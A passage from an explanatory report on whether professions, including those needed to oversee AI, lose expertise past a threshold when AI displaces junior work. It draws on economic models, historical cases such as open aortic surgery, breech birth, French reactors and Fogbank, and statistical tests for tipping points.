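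In the model, the profession recovers because juniors learn by doing tasks, at a rate that doesn't depend on how many seniors are left to teach them. If it did, recovery would be less certain. The number of seniors falls to 24 before settling at 29, so if the profession needed at least 26 to sustain itself, the temporary freeze would cause a permanent collapse. Whether a profession recovers from a freeze therefore depends on whether teaching and courses survive it.

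Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics*, find that an economy can get stuck in a state where people learn little on the job. In their model, people learn by doing junior tasks and later become managers, who use AI to create new tasks for the next juniors. If people can learn only a little on the job, there is one long-run outcome. If they can learn a lot, long-run outcomes come in pairs, one better and one worse. In the better outcome, firms automate few junior tasks and people learn quickly. Junior pay is also lower, which gives firms less reason to automate. In the worse outcome, firms automate most or all junior tasks and people learn little or nothing.

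Cheaper AI has opposite effects depending on how quickly people are learning. Where they are learning quickly, it helps managers create more tasks, which gives juniors more to learn from. Where they are learning slowly, it leads firms to automate more, and learning can fall to zero. Afrouzi and colleagues call this a "human-capital trap". Firms' profits are about the same in both outcomes, so employers would have little reason to escape it. Each firm is also too small to affect how fast people learn across the economy, so many firms would have to limit automation at once to change it.

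They warn against a general tax on AI because it would discourage managers from using AI to create new tasks as well as to automate existing ones. They prefer taxing the profits from automating existing tasks and subsidising spending on new ones at the same rate.

Counting junior posts would not always reveal such a trap. Catrinescu models a firm with junior and senior staff whose AI gradually learns to do work that once required judgment. In the model, junior hiring falls at first and reaches its lowest point in 2027. Juniors using AI then take over tasks from seniors because juniors cost a third as much, and their share of the workforce rises from 58% to 66% by 2035. But people become seniors only by practising on tasks that AI doesn't cover, and there are fewer of those every year. The firm can therefore have many juniors and still stop producing seniors, unless it deliberately gives juniors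 those tasks and makes them answerable for the results.

The dates depend on assumptions about how quickly firms adopt AI and how quickly AI absorbs expert judgment, and Catrinescu has no measurement of the second. The order of events is more informative. In the standard case, the firm has enough seniors until 2032. By 2035, its output is only 1.5% lower, but its capacity to do the work AI does not cover has fallen by 41%.

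### Would higher pay bring trainees back?

A shortage of scan readers that raises their pay and draws students back also gives employers more reason to teach, because each trained reader is worth more. In the earlier example where AI alone produces $200,000, raising the value of an expert's work from $300,000 to $450,000 would double the value of training to the employer, from $0.81 million to $1.62 million.

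Higher pay does not help if trainees cannot use their future earnings to pay for training. Suppose qualifying would add $50,000 a year to someone's income for 30 years. At 10% interest, that is worth about $470,000 on the day they qualify, so they would be willing to pay a large sum for the training. But Ide points out that a lender cannot repossess knowledge, and trainees with no savings cannot pay a firm to train them. Loans, grants and agreements to accept lower pay after qualifying could all help, according to Kellogg Insight. Governments can also share the cost. Garicano cites Singapore, which refunds up to 90% of wage costs when firms provide certified training. Professions that already have student loans or public funding should be better protected than those that rely entirely on junior work to fund training.

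Pay may also rise too late. Employers in Catrinescu's model first run short of seniors in 2032. A student who responded then by starting ten years of training would qualify in 2042, after some of the people who could have taught them had retired. Students also have to guess whether AI will take over the job before they qualify. Palazzo (2026), in *Rethinking Investments in Human Capital in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, models this choice using US employment projections and finds that cautious people avoid careers with unclear futures, reducing employment in the most uncertain one by up to 7%. A pay rise would have to compensate them for that risk.

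AI can limit how far experts' pay rises, because a hospital will not pay an expert more than it would lose by letting AI work alone. Suppose an expert prevents errors that would cost the hospital $100,000 a year and its patients $400,000. However scarce experts become, the hospital will pay at most $100,000 a year for that protection unless it is liable for the harm to patients. The ratio that Garicano and Rayo use also omits benefits to people other than the employer when it measures only what employers can sell. Training could therefore stop paying for hospitals while society still had good reason to want it.

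How much experts earn also depends on the kind of AI. Garicano expects an assistant with expert knowledge to narrow the pay gap between beginners and experienced people, because it would let beginners produce almost as much. In *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), he adds that people's time can keep some value even when AI works autonomously, as long as computing power is scarce compared with the problems worth solving. If computing is practically free and autonomous AI surpasses nearly everyone, people may have little left to contribute. Society could not then rely on higher pay to attract new experts, even if it still wanted people who could check the AI.

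AI could instead keep a profession going by speeding up training. In the model by Friebel and colleagues, the number of new seniors depends on the number of juniors times how fast they learn. If junior posts fell by 19%, the supply of new seniors would stay the same if the remaining juniors learned about 23% faster. Firms in the model respond to faster learning by employing fewer juniors and more seniors, so the supply of experts can grow while junior employment falls.

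Good tutoring would also reduce onboarding costs. If it halved them from $500,000 to $250,000 in the earlier example, training would pay until AI alone produced about $274,000 a year, up from $245,000. That would delay the end of training only briefly if AI were improving quickly.

Tutoring can preserve oversight only if juniors learn to do the work unaided sooner, not just faster with AI's help. The results from the hint-giving mathematics tutor are encouraging, but passing an exam is far from having the judgment of an experienced radiologist. Universities could use such tools to bring students above the level of AI before they start work, as Rayo suggests. Students would still need real cases that AI cannot handle, and in medicine only an employer with patients can provide those.

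## Professions and industries that lost or kept their skills

Several professions lost most of their practice long before AI could do their work, because a better technique arrived or customers stopped ordering. Their histories cover decades, compared with about four years of data on AI. The questions for each case are how far practice fell, whether training stopped once practice reached some level, whether skill disappeared faster after that, and whether it came back and what that took.

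### Open surgery on the aorta

An abdominal aortic aneurysm is a bulge in the body's largest artery that can burst and kill. Surgeons used to repair it by opening the abdomen and sewing in an artificial vessel. From about 2000, they increasingly threaded a stent, a fabric tube on a metal frame, up through an artery in the groin instead. Some patients still need the open operation because a stent doesn't suit their anatomy or has become infected.

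*Trends in annual open abdominal aortic surgical volumes for vascular trainees* (2022) estimates that US surgeons did 18,619 open aneurysm repairs in 2006 and 2,850 in 2017, a drop of 85%. A forecast published in 2014 had extrapolated the decline to predict about 2,200 operations at teaching hospitals in 2020. It also predicted that surgeons finishing a vascular fellowship, the last stage of specialist training, would by then have done about five each.

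The decline came even sooner than that. Teaching hospitals did roughly 2,300 open aneurysm repairs in 2017, about 80% of the total. But the fellows who graduated that year had logged an average of 11, down from 18.6 in 2006. This 41% drop was about half the percentage decline in operations.

Part of the explanation is that the remaining operations moved to teaching hospitals, whose share rose from 55% to 80%. The number done there still fell by nearly 80%, so trainees probably also took part in a larger proportion of them. They had room to do so, since in 2011 they took part in only about 44% of open repairs at teaching hospitals. A graduate's log also covers several years, so it lags behind the decline in operations. The profession therefore seems to have got more training out of each operation as operations became scarce, which works against increasing returns. But once a trainee takes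 part in every remaining operation, any further decline directly reduces training.

The number of open repairs per trainee fell for years, but the decline did not accelerate. Sachs, Schermerhorn and Pomposelli (2011) report that open repairs per fellow halved between 1999 and 2008, from 44.1 to 21.6 a year. Elsayed, Zarrintan and colleagues, in *The Impact of Endovascular Repair of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms on Vascular Surgery*, also count operations from fellows' earlier training in general surgery, and find a fall from 36.9 in 2002 to 14.7 in 2019, or about 1.4 fewer each year.

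Surgeons disagree about whether this is enough. In *The decline of open abdominal aortic aneurysm surgery among individual training programs*, Smith, Andraska and colleagues (2020) used Medicare records to estimate that about half of senior trainees had exposure to fewer than five open repairs in 2014. In *The current status of aortic training among vascular surgery trainees*, Cui, West-Livingston and colleagues (2025) found that fellows graduating between 2013 and 2023 had done 17.5 on average, with little change in their open aortic experience over the period. The two figures are partly compatible, because the lower one covers a single year, while the higher one covers a whole training and includes aneurysms in other parts of the aorta. Smith and colleagues also found that a quarter of training programmes did fewer than ten open repairs a year, so a national average can remain stable while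 some programmes are no longer able to teach the operation.

Trainees also practise on related operations. Surgeons open the aorta to bypass blockages as well as to repair aneurysms, and bypass cases per fellow rose from 9.0 to 14.7 between 2006 and 2017, so fellows' total open aortic experience fell by only 7%. "An open aorta is an open aorta," Young Kim, senior author of the study by Cui and colleagues, told Vascular Specialist in *Vascular trainees better prepared for open aortic practice than commonly reported*. *The New Golden Age Of Aortic Training* (Lauve, DiLosa and colleagues, 2026) likewise reports 48.6 open aortic cases per fellow in 2021–2024, compared with 47.7 in 2007–2010, though fewer of the recent cases were aneurysms.

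Substitutes seem to work less well for the hardest operations. *Training In Complex Open Aortic Surgery Is Fading* (Hamouda, Kang and colleagues, 2026) covers operations such as removing infected grafts and repairing aneurysms that extend into the chest. Fellows' cases fell from 11.0 in 2001 to 5.7 in 2024, with statistical breaks in 2009 and 2022. Those breaks are weak evidence of sudden losses, because a method that searches for breaks can also divide a steady decline into steps. The larger concern is that stents have replaced open surgery in simpler cases, so trainees have fewer easy operations to prepare them for the difficult ones. Overseers would face the same problem if AI handled routine work and passed on the exceptions.

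It is unclear how much skill vascular surgeons have lost. Shirasu, Furuya and colleagues followed six young surgeons at a Japanese hospital and concluded in *Learning Curve Analysis to Determine Operative Requirements for Young Vascular Surgeons* (2019) that the surgeons needed about 30 open repairs to become satisfactory, nearly twice the American average. They also cite data from 11 European countries and Australia in which the death rate after open repair rose from 3.9% to 4.4% as stents spread, especially in hospitals that did few operations. But by then surgeons were using stents for many of the easier patients, which would raise the death rate after open repair even if nobody's skill had changed.

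*Mortality after open aortic aneurysm surgery by Australasian surgeons* (Beiles and Walker, 2016) compared surgeons who qualified before 2006 with those who qualified later. Of the later group's open-repair patients, 15% died, compared with 9.8% of the earlier group's, but the later group also treated more aneurysms that had already burst. After adjustment for such differences, when the surgeons qualified no longer had a significant effect on mortality.

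So an 85% fall in practice did not stop training in the US, but it may be too early to say the skill will last. A surgeon who qualified in 1999, when fellows did 44 open repairs a year, could be teaching into the 2030s, and nobody yet knows how well people who learned on 11 will train their successors. ACGME, the accrediting body, requires at least 15 open aortic cases from anyone graduating in 2024 or later (*Defined Category Minimum Numbers*, 2022).

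### Vaginal breech birth

About 4% of babies are in the breech position, bottom or feet first, at the end of pregnancy. In 2000, a large randomised study, the Term Breech Trial, found that planned caesareans were safer for them than planned vaginal births. Doctors in the Netherlands responded by raising the caesarean rate for these babies from 50% to 80% within two months. In Australia and New Zealand, the share of obstetricians who routinely offered vaginal breech birth fell from 72% to 20% after the trial, according to a survey in *The management of breech pregnancies in Australia and New Zealand*.

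News of the trial caused this change, though on a chart it would look like a collapse. Doctors could still deliver breech babies vaginally when they stopped offering to. The change also did some good, since deaths among Dutch breech babies roughly halved. In Denmark, the trial only extended an older trend. *Maternal outcomes of planned mode of delivery for term breech* puts the caesarean rate for these births at about 80% in the 1980s and 1990s and about 90% since the trial.

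The loss of skill came later, as doctors and midwives who had seen few breech births replaced those who had seen many. Staff still need the skill, because some women choose a vaginal birth and some breech babies are discovered only during labour. Walker, Das and colleagues (2023), in *How safe is it to plan a vaginal breech birth*, report that badly managed breech births account for 12% of British obstetric negligence claims for cerebral palsy, although only 0.3% of births are vaginal breech births.

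This loss could worsen with each group of trainees. *The Use of 360° VR Video, Educational Videos, and High‐Fidelity Physical Models* cites an Australian study in which only 48.1% of trainee obstetricians felt confident with vaginal breech birth, and trainees did not intend to offer it. If doctors who lack confidence don't offer it, the next trainees see fewer cases and become even less confident.

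National figures are at least consistent with such a feedback. *Impact of implementation of a breech clinic in a tertiary hospital* (Derisbourg, Costa and colleagues, 2020) reports that 10.3% of breech babies in Belgium were born vaginally in 2015, compared with 25.2% in France, which has very similar guidelines, and 34.5% in Norway. If the skill sustains itself only above some minimum, two countries with the same rules could settle at different levels. But differences in training traditions or fear of lawsuits might also explain the gap, and nobody has shown that Belgium fell below a level that France stayed above.

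The US looks like a case of hysteresis. Official guidance turned against planned vaginal breech birth after the trial and later relaxed, but *Maternal and neonatal outcomes associated with breech presentation* notes that doctors still deliver 95.5% of breech babies by caesarean. However, the conditions that led to the shift have only partly reversed, because planned vaginal birth still carries a somewhat higher risk for the baby. Many doctors and mothers would therefore prefer a caesarean even if plenty of doctors had the skill to deliver breech babies vaginally.

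Attempts to rebuild the skill have had very different results. A Brussels hospital with about 2,000 births a year opened a breech clinic in December 2015, with a team of specialists on call day and night. The share of its breech babies born vaginally rose from 4.3% to 43.5%. Outcomes for the babies did not differ significantly, but the study included only 115 women after the change and could easily have missed a rare harm. The clinic had a large advantage because four of its six obstetricians were already experienced. It needed to organise its experts and find patients for them, and the whole service was running within about five months.

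British hospitals had less experience with vaginal breech births to draw on. *The feasibility of team care for women* (Walker, Spillane and colleagues, 2023) describes OptiBreech, a project that trained specialist teams in England and Wales. Staff counted as proficient if they had attended at least ten vaginal breech births, including some with complications, and three in the past year. The project originally aimed to have a proficient staff member at 90% of the births, but several hospitals said their staff had too little experience for this to be realistic. It then aimed only to have someone who had completed the training course. Proficient staff attended 27 of the 40 vaginal births.

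At one of the leading hospitals, the first additional team member took 21 months to become proficient, partly because the pandemic left wards short of staff. The project estimated that training a senior midwife with little experience costs £10,213. Nearly half of that pays for her time at ten births, and about a quarter pays for support from a specialist. The estimate therefore assumes that the hospital already has a specialist, and a hospital without one would have to borrow or hire one first.

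Of the 29 hospitals that signed up, 13 never opened the study and three opened it without recruiting anyone. Money and expertise were among the obstacles, but some hospitals couldn't release staff, and at others senior doctors or midwives objected.

The proficiency standard implies a minimum size for a hospital. Vaginal breech births make up about 0.4% of British births, so a hospital with 5,000 births a year would have about 20 of them. If each counted towards one person's yearly quota of three, that would keep six people proficient. A hospital with 2,000 births could keep only two, too few to cover every night and weekend. Hospitals could keep more people proficient if two people shared each birth, or if a breech clinic attracted women from elsewhere. In some hospitals with experienced teams, vaginal breech births have risen to between 6% and 11% of all births. The minimum is based on a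 standard that researchers chose, not on an observed collapse of the skill, and it applies to a single hospital's own pool of skilled staff.

Concentrating cases works better for aneurysms, because surgeons can schedule most of the operations and send the patients to a teaching hospital. *Learning Breech Birth in an Upright Position Is Influenced by Preexisting Experience* argues that planned breech births can also go to expert centres, but that every obstetrician must still be able to handle an unexpected one. Oversight of AI includes both planned and unexpected work. A bank could send its yearly audit of an AI system to a few specialists, but if the system fails one night, the people on duty have to handle it.

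### Reactors and submarines

In industry, practice has sometimes stopped. France built most of its 58 reactors in the 1970s and 1980s, several a year. It began work on the last of them, Civaux 2, in 1991 and did not start another, Flamanville 3, until 2007. The owner, the utility EDF, expected to finish Flamanville 3 in 2012 for €3.3 billion. The reactor first supplied the grid in December 2024, and its construction cost had roughly quadrupled.

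Jean-Martin Folz, a former head of the carmaker Peugeot, investigated the delays for EDF. His report, *La construction de l'EPR de Flamanville* (2019), found that the industry had lost skills after the long pause, among project managers, designers, manufacturers and welders alike. Contractors had to repair welds in the main steam pipes, some of them very hard to reach. Skills had faded even though French firms had kept maintaining the existing reactors and had done some construction abroad. Maintenance apparently did not preserve the ability to run a large building site.

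Folz also blamed unrealistic estimates, a design that was far from complete when construction started, and unclear management. Any of these could have delayed the project even with experienced people. The economist Arnulf Grubler argued in *The costs of the French nuclear scale-up* (2010) that French reactors became more expensive to build throughout the original programme, when the industry had plenty of practice. Later work with better cost data found a smaller increase. It would therefore be a mistake to attribute the whole overrun to lost skill.

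China started building two reactors of the same type as Flamanville's at Taishan in 2009 and 2010, and both were in commercial operation by the end of 2019. They were also late, but took around half as long to build. Chinese builders had many other reactors under construction at the time and could learn from mistakes already made in Europe.

Flamanville shows what can happen after practice stops for 16 years, but not how much practice would have preserved the industry's skill. If France had started one reactor every four years, the industry might have kept most of its skill or lost nearly as much as it did. An industry that stops completely has no intermediate levels of practice to observe, so it provides little evidence about whether 40 hospitals out of 100 could sustain training.

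Researchers have at least tried to calculate an intermediate staffing level for submarine design. In the 2000s, the US Navy faced a period with no new nuclear submarine to design, for the first time since such submarines existed. Schank, Arena and colleagues at RAND, an American policy institute, compared the cost of keeping designers on with the cost of letting them go and rebuilding later. In *Sustaining U.S. Nuclear Submarine Design Capabilities* (2007), they concluded that the Navy should either keep more designers than it needed at the time or start designing the next class early and spread the work over more years.

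Their argument relies on the time it takes to train designers. Suppose a shipyard needs 800 designers, and each experienced one can train one recruit in three years. A yard that has kept 400 can be ready in three years. One that has kept only 100 will have 200 after three years, 400 after six and 800 after nine, which makes the submarine late. Below some workforce size, paying designers to stay costs less than the delay.

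This number is a minimum only in the sense that keeping fewer designers would be a worse budget decision. The yard with 100 designers recovers fully, and one with ten would too, but more slowly. RAND's calculation is therefore not evidence of a minimum viable stock, although a planner who treats the number as a floor will act much as if there were one.

Britain had already experienced such a gap after it designed the Vanguard class, which carries its nuclear missiles, and let much of its submarine workforce disperse. The next class, Astute, ran into serious design trouble, and the shipyard brought in help from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The first boat entered service in 2010, about five years late. Britain could recover this way because an ally had kept its own designers, and no country could have helped if all of them had paused at once.

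### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

A company may be unable to preserve a skill in documents alone if nobody practises it. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argued this about nuclear weapons design in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*. They interviewed designers at American weapons laboratories, who said their work depended heavily on judgment. Computer models of an explosion were approximations, and designers needed years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results to learn when to trust the models. MacKenzie and Spinardi call this judgment *tacit knowledge*, which people pass on through practice and personal contact because they can't fully write it down.

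They also looked at how the bomb spread. The Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but still needed four years after the war to test a copy. Britain's programme took about five years, although British scientists had worked on the original bomb at Los Alamos. Each country had to redo much of the work, so a written design evidently saved less effort than one might expect. Shortages of plutonium and industrial capacity also accounted for much of that time, so it is hard to say how much was due to missing know-how.

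MacKenzie and Spinardi conclude that if design stopped for long enough and the last designers died, people would have to reinvent nuclear weapons. They don't claim that reinvention would be impossible. Later generations would know that such weapons work, and would have better computers. No one has tested this prediction. The US has not exploded a nuclear device since 1992, but its laboratories have kept designers busy with simulations and other experiments.

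The US nearly lost the ability to make one component, a secret material called Fogbank that is used in the W76, a warhead for submarine missiles. It made Fogbank in the 1980s and then closed the plant. When it needed more in the 2000s, most of the people who knew the process had retired or left, and they had kept few records. The US Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that problems with Fogbank had added $69 million to costs and delayed the warhead programme by at least a year.

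According to an account published by Los Alamos, engineers rebuilt the process, but the new material was not good enough. They eventually found that an original ingredient had contained an impurity the material needed, and that modern purification was removing it. The original workers had not known this, so better records or a call to a retired expert might not have solved the problem. The skill still came back after a complete stop of many years, because the government was willing to pay for it and old samples remained for comparison.

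The Fogbank case supports the claim that weak sources of learning, such as manuals, remove a collapse threshold, because people recovered the process with no working expert to copy. But the recovery was expensive and took several years for a single material. An organisation that has to check AI while relearning how to do so may not have that long.

### Skill loss in whole populations

The best-known mathematical account of a threshold for losing skills concerns Tasmania. Rising seas cut the island off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago, leaving a population of a few thousand. Archaeologists find bone tools in older layers but none from about the last 3,500 years, and people also seem to have stopped eating fish with scales. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed that Aboriginal Tasmanians lost complex skills because too few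 people were learning them.

In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. A typical copy falls short of the original by an amount α, which is larger for skills that are harder to learn. Attempts vary, with a spread of β, so a lucky or talented learner occasionally surpasses the model. The more people try, the better the best attempt is likely to be. With *N* learners, skill changes in each generation by an average of

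β(ln *N* + 0.577) − α

If β is 1 and α is 7, skill holds steady with about 616 learners. Skill rises by 0.48 per generation with 1,000 learners and falls by 0.43 with 400. Simpler skills need fewer learners, about 31 if α is 4.

The critical level of 616 learners differs from the tipping point in Battu's model in that crossing it causes no sudden change. With 600 learners, skill falls by less than 0.03 per generation, too little for anyone to notice in a lifetime. The loss also reverses if the number of learners recovers, so there is no hysteresis. Because each skill has its own critical level, a population that slowly loses learners would lose its hardest skills first and its easiest last, and its total stock of skill could decline quite smoothly.

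Derex, Beugin and colleagues tested whether larger groups keep skills better in a laboratory study, *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity* (2013). They put 366 students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 and showed them how to make an arrowhead and a more complicated fishing net in a computer game. Over 15 rounds, participants could watch how other members of their group made theirs. Larger groups kept the two skills better and improved them more often. The experiment tested only four group sizes, so it couldn't show whether skills are lost below a critical size or decline gradually as groups shrink. An earlier paper-aeroplane experiment by Caldwell and Millen found no advantage in having more people to learn from.

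Vaesen, Collard and colleagues rejected the whole approach in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016). Henrich's result requires learners to find and copy the most skilled person in the population. If children learn mainly from their parents, as they do for many skills in small societies, extra people elsewhere make little difference. The paper also reviews archaeological and ethnographic studies and finds that population size poorly predicted the complexity of a society's tools. Among hunter-gatherers, environmental risk often explained toolkits better.

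Tasmanians may instead have stopped making some tools because they no longer needed them. The anthropologist Dwight Read raised this objection in 2006, asking whether the island's technology was adequate. Archaeologists can tell from the record when a tool disappeared, but not whether anyone tried to make one and failed.

Vaesen and colleagues found it implausible that learners in small societies copy the best expert rather than their parents. The assumption is more plausible for radiologists, who can learn from the best reader in the world through recordings and courses. Recordings also help learners copy more accurately, which lowers α and therefore the number of learners needed. In the example, reducing α from 7 to 6 cuts that number from 616 to about 227.

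### Why chess and Go survived

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, and AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016. People kept learning both games. Chess.com alone had 100 million registered members by the end of 2022, though many of them rarely play.

Professional Go players' decisions had improved little for decades, then became clearly better after AlphaGo. Shin, Kim and colleagues found this in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), which covers more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each move, they used a strong Go program to compare the chance of winning after the human's move with the chance after the program's preferred move. Players also tried more new moves after AlphaGo, and these were increasingly good.

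Tournaments prohibit AI during play, so players make these decisions unaided. However, some of the gain may come from memorised openings. Choi, Kang and colleagues found in *How Does AI Improve Human Decision-Making?* that AI training tools helped professionals most early in the game, when players can use moves prepared at home. Younger players benefited more than older ones, which is encouraging for training new experts.

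People kept practising for several reasons. Audiences want to watch people compete, so sponsors pay professionals even though a cheap computer plays better. Millions of hobbyists play for pleasure, and some of them turn professional or pay for coaching. Practice costs almost nothing, and a beginner's mistakes don't hurt anyone, as a medical trainee's might. Tournament rules also bar AI help, so competing soon exposes the weak skills of a player who relies on AI at home.

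Oversight has only partial equivalents. Radiologists have no paying audience, and a hospital wants the right diagnosis however it gets one. Some programmers and mathematicians practise for fun, but hardly anyone reads head scans or audits banks as a hobby. Free practice is the most promising of the four, at least in some fields. A hospital can give the same archive of old scans, with known outcomes, to any number of trainees, but a surgeon can't repeat an operation on the same aneurysm. Professions can also imitate tournaments with exams that exclude AI, although an exam gives people a reason to learn only if a job depends on passing it.

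Preserving a skill is also easier than preserving the ability to oversee a superior machine. A grandmaster today cannot reliably tell whether a leading chess program has chosen the best move. When the two disagree, the grandmaster assumes the program is right. Deferring to the program works in chess because the rules are fixed and moves can be tested in games between programs, but people overseeing AI need to find the cases where it is wrong.

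An episode in Go suggests that human skill can still contribute even when an AI is far stronger. Researchers trained a program to search for weaknesses in KataGo, a Go program far better than any human, and it found one. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, studied the weakness and beat a leading Go program in 14 of 15 games without a computer's help during play. It took a program to discover the flaw, but people could understand and exploit it because they knew the game well.

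### Was a critical level ever observed?

No one measured a level of expertise below which a profession's decline sped up in any of these cases. The levels for Tasmania, submarine design and breech teams are inferred or calculated. The loss of skill in France could have come from crossing a threshold or from 16 years of ordinary forgetting and retirement.

Open aneurysm repair provides the most informative figure because the number of operations fell a long way without reaching zero. If training in this operation has a collapse threshold, American surgeons had probably not crossed it when they were doing 15% as many repairs as in 2006. The same figure may not hold for AI oversight, because some patients can't have a stent and so guarantee surgeons some open repairs, while a hospital that delegates a task to AI may have no guarantee that its staff will keep doing it. The surgeons also had other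 open operations to practise on.

The choice of cases also biases the picture. Suppose practice falls by four-fifths in 50 professions and five of them collapse. Someone looking for lost skills will find those five and may conclude that such a fall causes collapse, because nobody reports on the other 45. Flamanville, Fogbank and Tasmania became famous because something was lost, so a list like this one overstates how common thresholds are. Chess and Go bias the list the other way, because people cite them for having survived. A fairer sample would include every operation that surgeons largely replaced in some period, whether or not the skill survived.

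| Case | How far practice fell | Did training stop? | Did the loss speed up? | Did the skill return, and at what cost? | Critical level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open aneurysm repair, US | 85% from 2006 to 2017 | No, but some programmes had very few cases | No clear sign | Never lost; the hardest operations are at risk | None observed |
| Vaginal breech birth | To about 4% of breech babies in the UK and US, 10% in Belgium, 25% in France | Not entirely, but many trainees saw few cases | The first drop was sudden because of a trial; later losses are poorly measured | Within months where experts remained; elsewhere slowly, at about £10,000 per midwife | Inferred for single hospitals from a proficiency standard |
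| Reactor construction, France | To zero new starts at home for 16 years | Largely, for running new building sites | Unknown | Partly, with a 12-year delay and about four times the planned cost, not all due to lost skill | None observed |
| Submarine design, UK and US | Long gap in the UK; the US expected one | Much of the UK workforce dispersed | Unknown | In the UK, about five years late and with American help | Calculated by RAND as the cheapest workforce to keep |
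| Fogbank, US | To zero for many years | Yes | Unknown | Yes, for $69 million and at least a year's delay | None observed |
| Tool-making, Tasmania | Some tools disappeared over thousands of years | Unknown | Unknown | Not before European contact | Inferred from a disputed model |
| Chess and Go | No collapse after machines won | No | No loss; professional Go improved | Never lost | None observed |

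## Testing whether data show a threshold

Nobody measured a critical level in the historical cases, but good records from a profession might show one. Researchers could compare how well smooth and broken curves fit the data, look for two clusters of outcomes, check whether recovery follows the same path as the decline, or measure how fast the profession recovers from small shocks, though each of these tests can mislead.

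### Four tests and how they mislead

Suppose researchers plot the expertise stock of 100 regions against the share of hospitals that still teach. A curve with a jump in it will nearly always fit better than a smooth one, because it has extra parameters for where the jump is and how big it is. A fair comparison penalises those parameters. A common score is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

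*n* ln(*E*/*n*) + *k* ln *n*

Here *n* is the number of observations, *E* is the sum of squared errors and *k* is the number of parameters. A lower score is better. With 100 observations, each extra parameter must reduce *E* by more than about 4.5% to lower the score.

This comparison works only if there are regions on both sides of the jump. If the threshold is at 40% and more than half of the hospitals in every region teach, the two curves fit equally well. The stocks also need time to settle, and that takes decades in a profession with 40-year careers. A smooth but very steep curve can look like a jump if few regions lie on the steep part.

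Looking for clusters doesn't require choosing a curve. If there are two stable outcomes, similar regions should fall into two groups with very different stocks. In Battu's model with increasing returns, when half of institutions hold back, the stock settles either near 0.71 or at zero. But clusters can also reflect an unmeasured difference, such as the fear of lawsuits that might explain why Belgium and France differ on breech births. The test also needs regions with separate stocks. If 100 regions all recruit from one another, their stocks rise and fall together and provide little more information than one region would.

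Researchers can test for hysteresis only where institutions have cut back their use of AI, and few have yet done so. A slow recovery can also look like a lasting loss. If training a specialist takes ten years, researchers would have to wait well over a decade after hospitals resumed teaching to tell the two apart.

Slower recovery from small shocks might warn of a collapse. Scheffer, Bascompte and colleagues, in *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), explain that systems usually recover more slowly as they approach a tipping point. Battu's model behaves this way too. The table shows how long the stock takes to recover half of a small loss, in the model's units of time.

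| Practice | Stock with increasing returns (γ = 2) | Time to recover half | Stock without them (γ = 1) | Time to recover half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.21 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| 0.51 | 0.60 | 2.9 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 0.25 | 0 | none | 0.25 | 2.8 |

Recovery slows in both versions, so slowing alone doesn't prove that there is a threshold. With increasing returns, though, it slows while most of the stock is still there. Such early slowing would be stronger evidence of a threshold, but still not conclusive, because, as Scheffer and colleagues note, the same signals can appear near a steep change without a jump.

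Researchers who can't apply shocks can study ordinary fluctuations instead. When recovery is slow, each year's figure is closer to the last one, and the effects of successive shocks accumulate. If a share *a* of any deviation remains a year later, the variance of the deviations is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²), so it roughly quadruples as *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9.

Headcounts are a poor test for a threshold. If 2.5% of readers retire each year and the number of newcomers is fixed, *a* is 0.975 even in a healthy profession. Figures that respond faster would be more useful, such as how many training places hospitals fill or how long they take to replace a teacher.

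Scheffer and colleagues point out that a sudden shock, or a rapid and permanent change in outside conditions, can shift a system without any of these warning signs. AI is improving over months and professions respond over decades, so any collapse of oversight could well come without warning.

### A model that predicts collapse

*The enrichment paradox*, by the engineers Park, Kim and Han, is the most ambitious attempt so far to connect a threshold model to data. Its model has one equation for human capability, *H*, and one for the share of tasks that people delegate, *D*. Both variables run from 0 to 1.

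*dH*/*dt* = α(*H* + ε)(1 − *H*)(1 − *D*) − β*HD*

*dD*/*dt* = *g*(*K* − *H*)*D*(1 − *D*) + δ*D*(1 − *D*)*D̄*

In the first equation, people gain skill at rate α on tasks they do themselves and lose it at rate β on tasks they delegate. The small number ε, usually 0.01, lets people relearn a skill from nothing. In the second, *K* is AI's capability, and people delegate more when AI is better than they are. They also copy others' average delegation, *D̄*, with strength δ. The paper writes *g* as γ, which is unrelated to Battu's γ.

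The simulation followed 100 people over 200 steps, with 50 runs at each level of AI capability (*K*). Average human capability stayed above 0.80 when *K* was below 0.80. It was 0.59 when *K* was 0.85, 0.16 at 0.90 and about 0.05 at 0.95. The paper concludes that there is a critical threshold near *K* = 0.85.

The paper also tests a rule that people must do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With *K* at 0.9, a 20% rule raised final capability from 0.159 to 0.305. The paper describes this as preserving "92% more capability", which means 92% more than without the rule. People in the simulation start at 0.8, so they lose more than 60% of their capability even with the rule. Capability stayed above 0.5, the level the paper treats as resilient, only when people did 40% of tasks unaided. Unreliable AI had a similar effect, because every failure forced people to practise. If AI was unavailable a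 quarter of the time, capability settled at 0.346, compared with 0.127 if it never failed.

### The fit to school test scores

The main empirical evidence comes from PISA, the OECD's international tests of 15-year-olds. Park, Kim and Han fitted their first equation to 102 average mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the share of people online as a measure of delegation. They report a BIC of 521 for this equation, compared with 541 for a separate straight line in each country and 547 for exponential decay (lower is better).

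This result depends on how the paper counts parameters. It counts three for its own model, 16 for exponential decay and 30 for the straight lines. Exponential decay needs so many because every country has its own starting level. But the paper's own model needs a starting level for each country too, and the paper doesn't explain how it sets these or why it leaves them out of the count. With 102 observations, each parameter adds 4.6 to the BIC, so counting 15 starting levels would raise the model's BIC to about 590, the worst of the three.

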